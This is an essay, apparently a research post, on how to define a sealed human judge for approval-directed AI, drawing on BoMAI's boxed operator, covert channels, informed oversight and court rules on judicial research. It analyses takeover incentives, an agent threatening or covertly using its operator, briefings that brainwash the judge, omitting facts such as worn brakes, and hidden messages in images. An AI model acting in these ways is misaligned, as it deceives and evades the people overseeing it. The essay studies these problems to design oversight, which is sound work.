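Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which learns to earn rewards from a human operator. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would do better by taking over the world, and with it the supply of rewards, than by doing its work, so they propose locking the operator in a physical room with the agent's computer.

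At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards, and the door stays shut until the episode ends. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer records a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. Each episode has a time limit. If the agent proposes a route for the convoy, Hugh has to reward the proposal before he can find out whether the trucks arrived, so nothing that happens on the road can affect the agent's rewards in that episode.

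The design for the room is elaborate, though Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box with nothing but his clothes. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where he can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart, and he types by blocking laser beams with his hands. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. (Cohen and colleagues rate the job as much safer than coal mining.)

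Their argument that the box would work assumes that information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes, and that he cannot control any particles he emits that pass through glass. Under these assumptions, they argue, engineers could keep the information he sends out during an episode below any chosen limit.

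A locked room isn't enough, because the agent has to learn how its world works and could get it wrong. It might believe that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell contains, and that an operator who had gone home could get somebody to tamper with the cell. As long as nobody has tampered with it, this belief predicts the rewards as well as the true one does. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize any model of the world that needs a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, 20 extra cells cut a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million.

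This penalty works only if the room is opaque. Nothing the agent does can then reach the outside world and return during an episode, so an accurate model can treat the outside as frozen until the door opens. The room also has a limited number of states. The theorem assumes that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true one if its rewards depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. It also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually stops planning with such models for good.

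Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence that modelling a larger system takes more memory. They compared ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard and found that good agents for larger environments generally used wider neural networks. The support is thin, because two of the tasks were each described by 24 numbers, yet one agent's network was four times as wide as the other's. As they acknowledge, the comparison also doesn't test whether adding an outside world to a model of a room takes more memory, which the theorem requires.

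The theorem also sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, still makes only informal claims about the period before then. It argues that the agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. According to the 2019 paper, this should happen before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

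This design does not define approval, and Cohen and colleagues did not intend it to. Their seal limits what the agent has reason to influence. The operator may arrive remembering the morning's news and the last episode, and he can go home before the next one. He is there because some work, such as constructing a good argument, needs a person to grade it. They say that his presence is not a safety measure.

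The operator is also alone with the agent he is grading. Christiano's recorded person receives no messages from the AI, and the AI does not control QACI's opening question, but BoMAI can write anything on the operator's screen. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has a reason to give convincing answers, which are correct only insofar as the operator can tell the difference. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless he gives it high rewards. They think he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left, since the agent could carry it out only through him. That seems right about an open threat, but the agent could also use him without his knowing it.

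| Design | Who is sealed | By what means | For how long | With what tools | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded person (Christiano, 2012) | A model of a person, fitted to a recording | A calculation that takes no input from outside | A century in the informal illustration | An unlimited computer and anything he builds with it | One number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible |
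| Desk (Christiano, 2014) | A hypothetical version of the person | No seal: "completely normal conditions" | A few hours | Whatever is normally at the desk | A rating for each action |
| Interval (Leake and Persson) | A real person in an altered past | No seal: only the question file changes, and the world runs on | About a week by custom, with repeats from the same start | Whatever the person had at the time, plus further calls to QACI | Text, which the definition reads as a rule for scoring actions |
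| Office (Cohen and colleagues) | A real operator, together with the agent's computer | Glass, near-vacuum, concrete and a Faraday cage | One episode, up to a time limit | A screen, and laser beams for typing | Replies, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step |

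## What it takes for a rating to depend only on what the judge is shown

Concrete walls and a vacuum could keep the world away from Hugh for an evening, but his rating still might not depend on the briefing alone. He might arrive tired, find the room cold, or happen to think of his brother-in-law, who drives a truck. To see what else the designers have to settle, write his rating as

y = f(x, s, e, w, u)

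The judge's rating depends on five inputs. The briefing is x. The judge's starting state, s, is his memories, beliefs, mood and bodily condition when the door closes. The room, e, includes its computer, files, comforts and time limit. Everything that happens outside during the episode is w, and u is chance, such as whether a particular nerve cell fires. These determine the rating almost by definition, because u covers whatever the others leave open, but an approval function has to determine it from the action alone.

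The seal deals only with w. It holds if, for any two courses that outside events might take, w and w′,

f(x, s, e, w, u) = f(x, s, e, w′, u)

for every x, s, e and u. A bus may or may not slide off a mountain road while Hugh is in the room, and his rating will be the same either way. The designers can then drop w from the formula. But if the bus crashed at breakfast and Hugh entered the room at noon, the accident is part of s, and the seal has shut it in with him.

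The designers therefore also have to choose one starting state, s₀, and one room, e₀. They need a briefing rule, x(a), that turns each action a into a single description. Finally, they have to deal with chance. If they average over it, the approval function is

V(a) = E[f(x(a), s₀, e₀, u)]

where E is the average over u, weighted by probability. Suppose some of a simulated Hugh's nerve cells fire at random, so that he rates a convoy 0.9 in 80% of runs and 0.2 in the rest. Then V is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The designers could instead write a list of random numbers into the definition and use the one rating it produces, either 0.9 or 0.2. Averaging seems the better choice, because with a fixed list a trivial change in the briefing might tip Hugh from one answer to the other. Neither method works on a living Hugh, who rates the convoy once, with whatever luck he has that evening.

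### Non-interference

Computer security has a similar condition for systems that hold secrets, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called non-interference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A system passes the test if deleting the first group's actions from every possible history would leave what the second group sees unchanged.

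Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the test as an equation. Adapted to Hugh, it is

R(h) = R(purge(h))

where h is a history of events, R(h) is the rating Hugh gives at the end of it, and purge(h) is the same history without the outside events. Suppose Hugh receives his briefing, a bus crashes, his sister rings, and he gives his rating. Purging this history leaves only the briefing and the rating. If the room is sealed, he gives the same rating in both histories.

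The test gives the wrong result if a storm warning arrives before the briefing and somebody copies it in. Deleting the warning from the history then also changes the briefing, which changes the rating. The room fails the test even though it is working as intended, because the designers want the weather to affect Hugh, but only through the briefing.

Rushby's report is about requirements of this kind, which he called channel control. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message has to pass through an encryption unit, while the header, which has to stay readable, goes around the unit through a bypass. Nothing may reach the network side by any other route. According to Rushby, Goguen and Meseguer's original way of expressing such requirements was incorrect, as they later recognized, and Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory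 one. They looked at what follows each event. A storm warning at six o'clock is allowed to affect Hugh's rating if his briefing goes in at seven, but a warning at eight is not, unless somebody sends him another briefing.

Rushby noted that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Specifying what the briefing must say is also a separate problem, since a room could meet the condition even if Hugh only ever received a false weather report.

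The test also doesn't detect the effect of the starting state, because both histories begin from the same one. Hugh could rate the same material differently on Monday and Tuesday because he slept badly in between, and the room would still pass on both days.

### Leaks

In a mathematical definition, such as Christiano's 2012 calculation, w cannot affect the result because it does not appear in the calculation. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems operated entirely by hand as well as computers, but they left out anything users learn from sources other than the system. Anyone who locks Hugh in a physical room has to account for everything that reaches his senses, including a thud in the corridor or a draught under the door.

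Any list of the ways the outside world could influence the judge would probably miss a few. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered leaks in the other direction, where a program given a customer's confidential data passes it to the program's owner. The program could hide the data in the bill it sends, or it could vary its load on the computer so that another program could read the message from changes in speed. Lampson called the second kind of route a covert channel, because it was not meant to carry information at all. He noted that with a suitable code, any effect above zero can carry a message reliably, however faint it is. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

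The same thing could happen in reverse. Suppose everyone in the district turns on their heaters on nights when the pass ices over, which dims the lights in Hugh's room a little. The dim room might make him gloomier about convoys even if he never works out the connection.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such a channel. For Hugh's room, the designers would set the light, the temperature and the computer's delays in advance. Lampson thought enforcing this rule might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the size of the leak as a less demanding alternative. That could be enough for many decisions. If leaks can move any of Hugh's ratings by at most 0.02, then two ratings more than 0.04 apart will stay in the same order whatever leaks in.

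Time is particularly hard to keep out. In a 1975 paper, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Steven Lipner considered giving each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. It was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Hugh can tell roughly when it is supper time, and if he hears about a convoy then, he may assume it will cross the pass in the dark. A simulated Hugh's hunger follows a simulated clock, which the designers can start at the same hour for every episode.

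### Three definitions of approval for the convoy

A perfect seal still would not settle what Hugh should know about the weather. Suppose he rates sending the trucks 0.9 if a report says the pass is clear and 0.1 if it warns of a storm, and that the report warns of a storm on 30% of nights. The average informed rating is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Now suppose Hugh is in the room without a report. He could rate the plan 0.3 rather than the 0.66 one might expect. He may think storms are more common than they are. If p is the probability he gives to a storm, his average rating is 0.9 − 0.8p, which equals 0.3 when p is 75%. Or he may know the right probability and still give the plan a low mark because he thinks nobody should send trucks over a mountain without checking the forecast.

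Suppose also that he rates holding the convoy at 0.5 whatever he knows about the weather. Arthur's decision then depends on which definition of approval the designers chose:

| Definition | Arthur has not read the report | Arthur has read a storm warning | Arthur has read that the pass is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's briefing includes tonight's report | 0.66, send | 0.1, hold | 0.9, send |
| Hugh's briefing has no report | 0.3, hold | 0.3, hold | 0.3, hold |
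| Average of Hugh's two informed ratings, with storms fixed at 30% | 0.66, send | 0.66, send | 0.66, send |

If the briefing includes tonight's report, there is a fact about what Hugh would read and therefore about how he would rate the convoy. Arthur can be uncertain about that fact and learn it by reading the report. There was no such fact for Arthur to be uncertain about with the hypothetical Hugh on the beach.

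Fixing the average in the definition gives the same answer as long as Arthur has not read the report. But once Arthur has read a storm warning, it sends the trucks into a storm it knows is coming. Leaving the report out prevents this, but the town on the far side never gets its supplies. All three definitions are exact. Most people would prefer the one that includes the report because they care about the drivers and the town, which are not part of the condition for a seal.

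### Isolated, deterministic, informed, uninfluenced

"Sealed" can suggest four different properties, and a judge may have some without the rest. Two of them are isolation, which is the condition on w, and determinism, which means that the same briefing always gets the same rating. If Hugh settles close cases by tossing a coin, he can be perfectly isolated but not deterministic.

A judge can also be deterministic without being isolated. If physics involved no chance, QACI's Hugh could read the newspapers and phone his sister and still always give the same answer to the same question, because the newspapers and his sister would be the same each time. Designers can therefore make his answer a function of the question by fixing the outside world at some state w₀ instead of shutting it out, if they can specify w₀.

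An informed judge knows what he needs to rate the action. Under approval-direction, that includes everything relevant that Arthur knows. The Hugh with no weather report may be isolated and deterministic, but he is not informed. A Hugh with a telephone might be better informed than a Hugh with or without the report, but he would not be isolated.

Finally, the judge may or may not be free from the influence of whoever chooses his input. Suppose Arthur writes the briefing and may use any accurate wording. Hugh rates sending the trucks 0.4 if he reads that there is a 30% chance of a storm, and 0.6 if he reads that there is a 70% chance of clear weather. He still rates holding at 0.5. Arthur will choose the cheerful wording and send the trucks. In effect, it is using

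V(a) = max f(x, s₀, e₀)

where the maximum is over every accurate briefing x that describes a. (Chance plays no part in this example.) This is an exact function, and the outside world cannot disturb it, but it measures how good an action can be made to sound. A fixed rule for wording the briefing would stop Arthur from choosing between the two descriptions. It would not stop Arthur from choosing an action because of the effect that an honest description of it would have on Hugh.

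### Starting again from the same state

If Hugh rates one action after another, he begins each episode in the state the last one left him in. His hundredth rating then depends on the ninety-nine earlier briefings as well as its own. He might rate an eight-truck convoy 0.6 if he sees it first, but 0.4 if he has just seen a plan that does the same job with four trucks. If holding the convoy back is rated 0.5, whether Arthur sends it would depend on the order of the questions.

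Resetting Hugh prevents this. In *Modeling AI control with humans*, Christiano imagines a simulated person who communicates by sending and receiving zeros and ones. The people running the simulation can save a snapshot at any moment and restart from any snapshot. To use this setup for judging, they would load a snapshot of Hugh, send him the briefing, read his rating, and load the same snapshot again for the next question.

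Christiano had a different purpose. He asks whether people could build a trustworthy system out of simulated workers who want high scores and stand in for AIs. After each score the worker has time to rest, and then everything except the worker returns to its earlier state. This resets the surroundings but not s. Christiano also describes a procedure in which the worker learns from a series of scored examples, after which the operators take a snapshot and use it indefinitely. An approval function needs a frozen snapshot like this, because the function would keep changing if Hugh kept learning while he judged.

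The room has to be reset as well. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not carry information from one call to the next. If Hugh can leave a file on the computer noting that four trucks were enough, the next Hugh will read it, and the earlier session can affect his rating even though his memory was wiped.

A reset also makes the hypothetical judge less like a real person doing the same job. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty on Arbital when discussing a "pseudo-genie", a system that acts on its predictions of a person's responses. He considered the claim that such a system would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if a version that actually consulted the person would have failed too. He thought this seemed true only if nothing else went wrong. For example, the person might behave differently without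 having actually met the last ninety-nine simulated questions. Unlike a reset Hugh, a real Hugh might be bored enough by the hundredth convoy to approve anything, and he might also have become good at spotting bad plans.

Hugh also cannot compare one plan with another. He might give both the eight-truck plan and the four-truck plan 0.7 because each looks reasonable on its own. The designers could describe both in one briefing, but his rating of each would then depend on what else was listed, and whoever wrote the list could make a favourite look better by putting a bad plan next to it. A better remedy might be to let Hugh rate a few hundred practice convoys before anyone takes the snapshot, so that every later Hugh would begin with the same experience and perhaps the same standards.

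### The briefing as a way in

Removing the briefing would stop Arthur from influencing Hugh through it. In an early discussion of Christiano's 2012 essay, one participant gave this kind of answer to the worry about an easily satisfied goal. The participant described the problem as the reverse of the usual one of keeping an AI in a box, because here the person is in the box and the designers have to keep the AI out. The participant argued that an AI cannot control a program that takes no input from it, so the hypothetical program should take no input at all and output its result blindly.

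The same participant thought the AI should control the final number but not the people who decide how to calculate it. Another suggested that this was more a precaution than a fundamental distinction, and that the people inside might relax it once they understood enough theory to safely simulate part of the AI.

The 2012 definition can leave x empty because it needs only one number. An approval function needs x to vary with the action, because otherwise Hugh would have no basis for preferring one action to another. The briefing for sending the trucks has to differ from the briefing for holding them, so Arthur can affect what Hugh reads by choosing which actions to consider. QACI avoids this because Hugh writes his scoring rule in advance and never sees Arthur's actions.

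A briefing could manipulate the judge as well as mislead him. One reader of Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents imagined a simulated Hugh in a box with a dial for showing his approval. For every action Arthur could take, a copy of Hugh would read a detailed description and turn the dial. The reader thought this would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashed Hugh into approving. For example, if one possible action is to print a pamphlet, an accurate description has to include the text, which might be extraordinarily persuasive. Sealing Hugh off from the world doesn't prevent this, because the text is part of the briefing. Resetting him afterward protects later ratings, but not the one he has just given.

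Others replied that Arthur would find such a sequence only if it searched over whole sequences and asked Hugh to approve each one at once. They added that the harm would come from Hugh reading about the sequence, not from Arthur carrying it out. That is somewhat reassuring, since a description can be dangerous to read even if the action it describes is safe. But if Arthur chooses an action because its description overwhelms Hugh, Hugh's approval is no longer evidence that the action is good.

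Christiano later proposed showing the judge very little. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes this as part of a scheme in which a person solves hard problems by delegating pieces to machine-learned assistants. The person may receive only inputs from a limited set, and the designers try to verify that none of them can corrupt him. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases.

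With so few inputs, somebody could show Hugh each one and record his ratings in a table. The table would be an approval function in its simplest form, and it could replace him. At one input a minute, without sleep, Hugh would take about 190 years to rate 10⁸ inputs, although copies of him could share the work.

But nobody can describe tonight's convoy in two words, so somebody would have to break the decision into tiny questions and find a way to combine the answers. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that people who see a whole task use knowledge that they cannot always divide among its parts. For instance, a person who sees only fragments of a sentence will translate it less well. Hugh might notice that a plan for the convoy feels rushed, even though he couldn't tell from any single line. A smaller briefing makes him harder to corrupt, but it also limits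 what he can know about the thing he is rating.

### Choosing one function from the family

Sealing the room therefore gives the designers a family of approval functions, one for each combination of starting state, room, time limit and briefing rule. With three options for each, they have 81 functions to choose from. These might all be exact but could still give different ratings.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that choices about modelling hunger are value judgments in disguise. The same objection applies to choosing the conditions for any sealed judge. The paper's author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch and expects other people to have their own favourite conditions, but somebody has to choose one set for Hugh.

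Some of the designers' choices matter more than others. If Hugh refuses to send trucks into a forecast storm whether he is on the couch or on a walk, the couch makes no moral difference to that decision. Designers could estimate the ratings under many rooms and see whether Arthur's decision changes. By this test, the briefing rule matters a great deal. Arthur always holds the convoy without the weather report but sends the trucks on most nights with it, so the designers' choice partly determines how much risk falls on the drivers and how much on the town. Agreement between rooms would be encouraging, but the designers can compare only the rooms they have thought of, and Hugh is the judge in all of them.

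The objection does not favour leaving Hugh outside, because he also gives his ratings there after a particular lunch and for a particular length of time. Outside, those conditions are left to chance rather than chosen by the designers. An exact definition at least lets critics see the choices and argue about them, but it does not help decide which choices are right.

Designers who could not choose among the 81 functions might use them all and let Arthur send the convoy only if sending beats holding under every one. A single room that makes Hugh unusually nervous would then be enough to keep the trucks at home while the town ran short. Requiring only a majority would send the trucks on more nights and expose the drivers to more risk. Either way, the designers would again be deciding how to weigh the drivers' safety against the town's supplies.

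## Judging without news or the means to look things up

Sealing Hugh in a room deprives him of news of later events, facts he could have looked up, and the means to check his briefing. Say he enters at noon with a briefing about that night's convoy. If forecasters issue a storm warning for the pass at two o'clock, he won't hear about it. If he wonders whether the road has snow fences, he can't look it up. If the briefing says the trucks have new winter tyres, he can't find out whether that is true.

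The designers could fix some of this by storing a library on the computer in the room. It would work best for the snow fences, because Hugh could find a record of them if somebody had made one and added it before noon. The library is the same for every question, so his rating would still depend only on the briefing. The library can't include the two o'clock warning, because nobody had written it when the door closed. It might help a little with the tyres, if Hugh found the depot's purchase records or a table showing that nobody makes winter tyres for that model of truck. But he can't go and look at the trucks, and if the person who wrote the briefing also stocked the library, both may contain the same mistake.

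Missing news matters more if Hugh is a real person in a real room than if he is hypothetical. If a real Hugh thinks for three hours, his rating is three hours out of date when he gives it. No time passes outside while a hypothetical Hugh thinks, so when the storm warning arrives, Arthur can ask what Hugh would say to a briefing that includes it.

However, if a hypothetical Hugh always starts from the same snapshot, his knowledge gradually goes out of date. Suppose the designers take the snapshot in 2026 and a tunnel opens under the pass in 2031. Every later Hugh will think that the trucks have to go over the pass unless the briefing mentions the tunnel. The designers could add news of the tunnel to the library, but changing the library changes the approval function, so they would have to decide who may change it and when.

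### The price of a lookup

Suppose for now that Hugh makes the decision himself. Crossing is worth +1 in clear weather and −4 in a storm, holding is worth 0, and there is a storm on 30% of nights. These numbers measure how well things turn out, unlike the ratings from 0 to 1 in earlier examples. If Hugh sends the trucks without seeing a forecast, the expected value is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

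so he holds them and gets 0. If he can read an accurate forecast, he sends them on clear nights and holds them on the others, which gives

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The lookup is therefore worth 0.7. All of that value comes from clear nights, because Hugh would have kept the trucks at home on stormy nights anyway.

The result depends on the chance of a storm, p. Without a forecast, crossing is worth 1 − 5p, so Hugh sends the trucks if p is below 20% and holds them if p is higher.

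| Chance of a storm | Hugh's choice without a forecast | Expected value without it | Expected value with it | Value of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | Hold | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | Hold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Looking something up helps Hugh most when he is close to undecided and the answer would settle the matter. In July, when storms are rare, sealing him off from the forecast makes his judgment almost no worse.

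Hugh should follow the forecast even if it is right on only nine nights out of ten, in both clear weather and storms. He would then send the trucks out in clear weather on 63% of all nights and into a storm on 3%, for an expected value of 0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51.

A stored library can correct Hugh's idea of how common storms are, though it cannot supply tonight's forecast. Suppose he thinks storms happen on only 10% of nights. He would expect to gain 0.5 by sending the trucks without a forecast, but would lose 0.5 on average. With the library's weather records, he would learn that the true figure is 30% and hold the trucks instead. The records would be worth 0.5 to him, and tonight's forecast would be worth a further 0.7.

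### Knowing what Arthur knows

Under approval-direction, Arthur decides by predicting Hugh's ratings, and this changes which lookups matter. The example of the diamond in one of two boxes, from Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, can serve as a test of Christiano's standard that the judge must know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more".

Suppose Arthur's evidence makes it 80% likely that the diamond is in box A. If Hugh has the same evidence, he rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and Arthur takes A. If Hugh has also seen an X-ray of the boxes, he rates the right box at 1 and the other at 0. Arthur hasn't seen the X-ray, so it thinks there is an 80% chance that Hugh favours A, and it still takes A. But if Hugh lacks Arthur's evidence and has heard only an old rumour that the diamond is in B, Arthur predicts that he would approve of B, and takes the box it believes is probably empty.

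This can be put exactly. Let U(a) be how good action a turns out to be, F what Arthur knows, and G what Hugh knows. Hugh rates each action at E[U(a) | G], which is its average value given his knowledge. Arthur chooses the action with the highest expected rating, E[E[U(a) | G] | F]. If G includes everything in F, a standard result about averages gives

E[E[U(a) | G] | F] = E[U(a) | F]

The right-hand side is the best estimate anyone could make from Arthur's knowledge alone. So Arthur acts as well as its knowledge allows, even if Hugh knows more. The result assumes that Hugh and Arthur weigh evidence the same way. It also assumes that Hugh's ratings measure how good each action is, which his all-or-nothing ratings in the bridge example did not.

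In the convoy example, putting the forecast in Hugh's briefing achieves nothing if Arthur has not read it. Arthur would expect Hugh to rate crossing at +1 with 70% probability and −4 with 30%, which averages −0.5, so it would hold the trucks every night. If Arthur has read the forecast and Hugh has not, the arrangement does harm, and the kind of harm depends on how common storms are. If storms come on 30% of nights, Hugh would rate crossing at −0.5, and Arthur would hold the trucks even on nights it knew would be clear. If they come on 10% of nights, Hugh would rate crossing at +0.5, and Arthur would send the trucks into storms it knew about.

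If neither Hugh nor Arthur has read the forecast, Hugh can still make use of it without leaving the room. Suppose one of the actions he rates is to read the forecast and send the trucks only if it is clear. He should rate this at 0.7, above both sending and holding, and Arthur will then look up the forecast. A sealed judge can get facts used this way without learning them himself. But he depends on Arthur to think of the action, and he has to take Arthur's word that it can get a forecast.

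Christiano's standard also requires caution. In an example he took from Yudkowsky, an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. Christiano argued that the user should approve only if the AI had enough justified confidence and the case was urgent enough for something so extreme. Hugh therefore needs to know how good Arthur's grounds are, so a briefing that gives only Arthur's conclusions is not enough.

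### Who fills the briefing

The "nothing more" argument specifies what Hugh must know but includes no way for him to learn it. Arthur may have considered many things before settling on a plan, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that even a judge smarter than the agent may not have thought of them.

One of its examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. Arthur solves the puzzle and writes down part of its answer. Hugh is better at Sudoku and quickly finds solutions of his own, but most of them differ from Arthur's, so he can't tell whether Arthur's part belongs to any complete solution. Arthur can fix this easily by including its whole solution in the briefing, which Hugh can check with a pencil. Being sealed in a room doesn't hinder Hugh when the briefing contains everything he needs to check the answer.

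In another example, Arthur has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Hugh cannot see whether a picture hides one, so he has to give every picture the same score, and Arthur has no reason to leave the messages out. According to a comment on the article, revealing the message is a short proof that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. The difficulty is therefore getting the arguments against an action in front of the judge. Hugh can check a convoy's timetable, like the Sudoku, by adding up the hours himself, but as with the cat pictures, he has no short proof that nothing important is wrong with the trucks.

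Arbital considers letting the judge see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. He would then have all the agent's information, but would need to understand something about how the agent's mind is built.

The designers could instead write a fixed list of topics for every briefing, such as the weather, the load and the state of the road. Arthur then can't leave out the weather, but the list may omit brakes because the designers didn't think of them. Alternatively, they could let Arthur choose what to include and reward it for being informative. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a proposal of this kind from Christiano, in which the agent tries to maximize the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. He identifies a problem when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

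Suppose Arthur knows that one truck has worn brakes. Hugh would rate crossing at 0.2 if the briefing mentioned the brakes and 0.9 if it didn't, and he rates holding at 0.5 either way. Without a bonus, Arthur does best to leave out the brakes and send the trucks, which scores 0.9. If a full explanation adds a bonus of b, then mentioning the brakes and holding the trucks scores 0.5 + b, so b has to be more than 0.4 for Arthur to do better by being honest. But with a large bonus, Arthur might prefer a needlessly complicated route because there is more to explain about it. The comment on *Informed oversight* warns that an agent rewarded this way will choose actions that give it a lot of information to convey.

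A library would sometimes let Hugh check the briefing well. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* discusses Christiano's example of an agent that has to write an original critical analysis using material from a library, without plagiarizing. The judge may not be able to spot copying by reading the essay alone, but if he has the same library, he can search it for suspicious sentences. This works only if the library contains whatever the agent copied from, so Hugh's library would have to be at least as large as Arthur's.

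When Hugh cannot check at all, he has to decide how far to trust the briefing. Suppose it either gives the true forecast or comes from somebody who writes "clear" every night. Following it is worth 0.7 in the honest case and −0.5 in the other. If q is the chance that the writer is dishonest, following the briefing is worth

0.7 − 1.2q

Hugh should follow the briefing unless q, the probability that its writer is dishonest, is above about 58%. When q is 25%, following it has an expected value of 0.4. A file of past briefings and the weather that followed might let him recognize the dishonest writer, although it would not show tonight's weather. He would then hold the trucks whenever he recognized that writer, and the expected value would rise to 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525.

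### Judges who may not look things up

American courts already ask people to decide cases without looking up facts themselves. Under Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently". Judges may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice, which are generally known and not subject to reasonable dispute. According to the American Judicature Society (2012), the ban was in the commentary to the association's 1990 code until 2007, when the association moved it into the code's text and added that it covers information in all media, including electronic ones.

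ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* explains that the ban concerns "adjudicative facts", such as who did what, when, how and with what motive. Judges may still research the law online, as American Inns of Court's *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research* notes. Hugh's designers might similarly give him reference works on mountain roads but leave tonight's events to the briefing.

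Courts draw the line for different reasons, which concern fairness between the two sides. The association's ethics opinion, as ABA Journal reports it, holds that decisions must rest on evidence available to all the parties, and that a judge should not also act as advocate and witness. Courts don't need a ruling to be a mathematical function of the file, and they don't seal judges off from the world. Unlike Hugh's room, they also have a remedy for leaks. If a judge accidentally receives an improper communication about the substance of a case, the American Bar Association's rule requires the judge to tell the parties promptly and let them respond.

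A dispute between federal appeal judges shows what can go wrong when judges are confined to the case file. Jeffrey Rowe, a prisoner in Indiana, suffered from acid reflux. The prison gave him a Zantac pill at 9:30 in the morning and another at 9:30 at night, but served his meals at four in the morning and four in the afternoon. He said that this left him in pain for five and a half hours after eating. A prison doctor, whom Rowe was suing, swore that the timing didn't matter. Rowe had no lawyer and no expert witness, and the trial judge ruled against him without a trial.

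In *Rowe v. Gibson*, Judge Richard Posner (2015) looked up the drug on medical websites, including those of the manufacturer and the Mayo Clinic, and found advice to take the pill 30 to 60 minutes before eating. He used the websites as support for the view that there was a real dispute, not as proof, and the defendants remained free to rebut them. The appeal court sent the claim back for further proceedings. Posner thought it "heartless to make a fetish of adversary procedure" when one side has no practical way to answer feeble evidence. He argued that adversary procedure works best when the sides are roughly equal, and here a prisoner faced a private law firm and the state attorney general. He contrasted modern judges with earlier English judges, who had no staff or libraries and could not deliberate before giving their views.

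Judge David Hamilton dissented on this claim. The legal system relies on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony, and neither applies to what a judge finds alone at a computer. He thought such research would turn the court into an advocate for one side. The record would also never close, and the parties would have to prepare for whatever a judge might find. Nobody had said how much research was enough or how reliable a website had to be.

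He also doubted that judges could understand what they found. The websites told readers to consult a doctor. He noted that the Mayo Clinic advised patients with Rowe's condition to take two pills a day and didn't mention meals, which seemed to him exactly the prison doctor's view. So two judges consulted the same website and drew opposite conclusions.

The third judge, Ilana Rovner, thought Rowe's own account of his pain was enough to decide the appeal. Posner said the result would have been the same without the research, but Hamilton did not believe this. If Posner was right, the lookup was worth nothing by the measure used for the convoy, because it could not have changed the decision. Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit* reports that the full court voted 4 to 4 on whether to rehear the case, so Posner's opinion stood.

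Hamilton's arguments are strong for an ordinary trial, where each side has good reason to bring out what the other would rather hide. They are weaker for Hugh, whose briefing comes from a single source that nobody in the room can contradict. He is in much the same position as the trial judge in Rowe's case, who had one expert statement from an interested party. But Hamilton's doubts about amateurs reading medical websites also apply to Hugh if he has to interpret avalanche tables. Posner's practical answer may suit both judges. He urged the trial judge to consider appointing a neutral expert, and Hugh can similarly give his highest rating to getting a forecast before anyone decides about the trucks.

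### People with the evidence in front of them

Experiments on human fact-checkers give some idea of how people use sources when they have them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) set up something close to Hugh's room on a screen. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, with a language model's verdict on whether the claim was true and the model's certainty as a percentage. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, but the researchers removed the names of the sources. They displayed the documents in the window instead of linking to them, partly to keep participants from doing their own research. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

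Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether or not the model was right and whether or not it gave an explanation. They opened the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed. Many also seem to have wanted information that the researchers had removed, since their comments suggest that they tried to guess how reliable the unnamed sources were. A briefing for Hugh should therefore probably say who issued the weather report.

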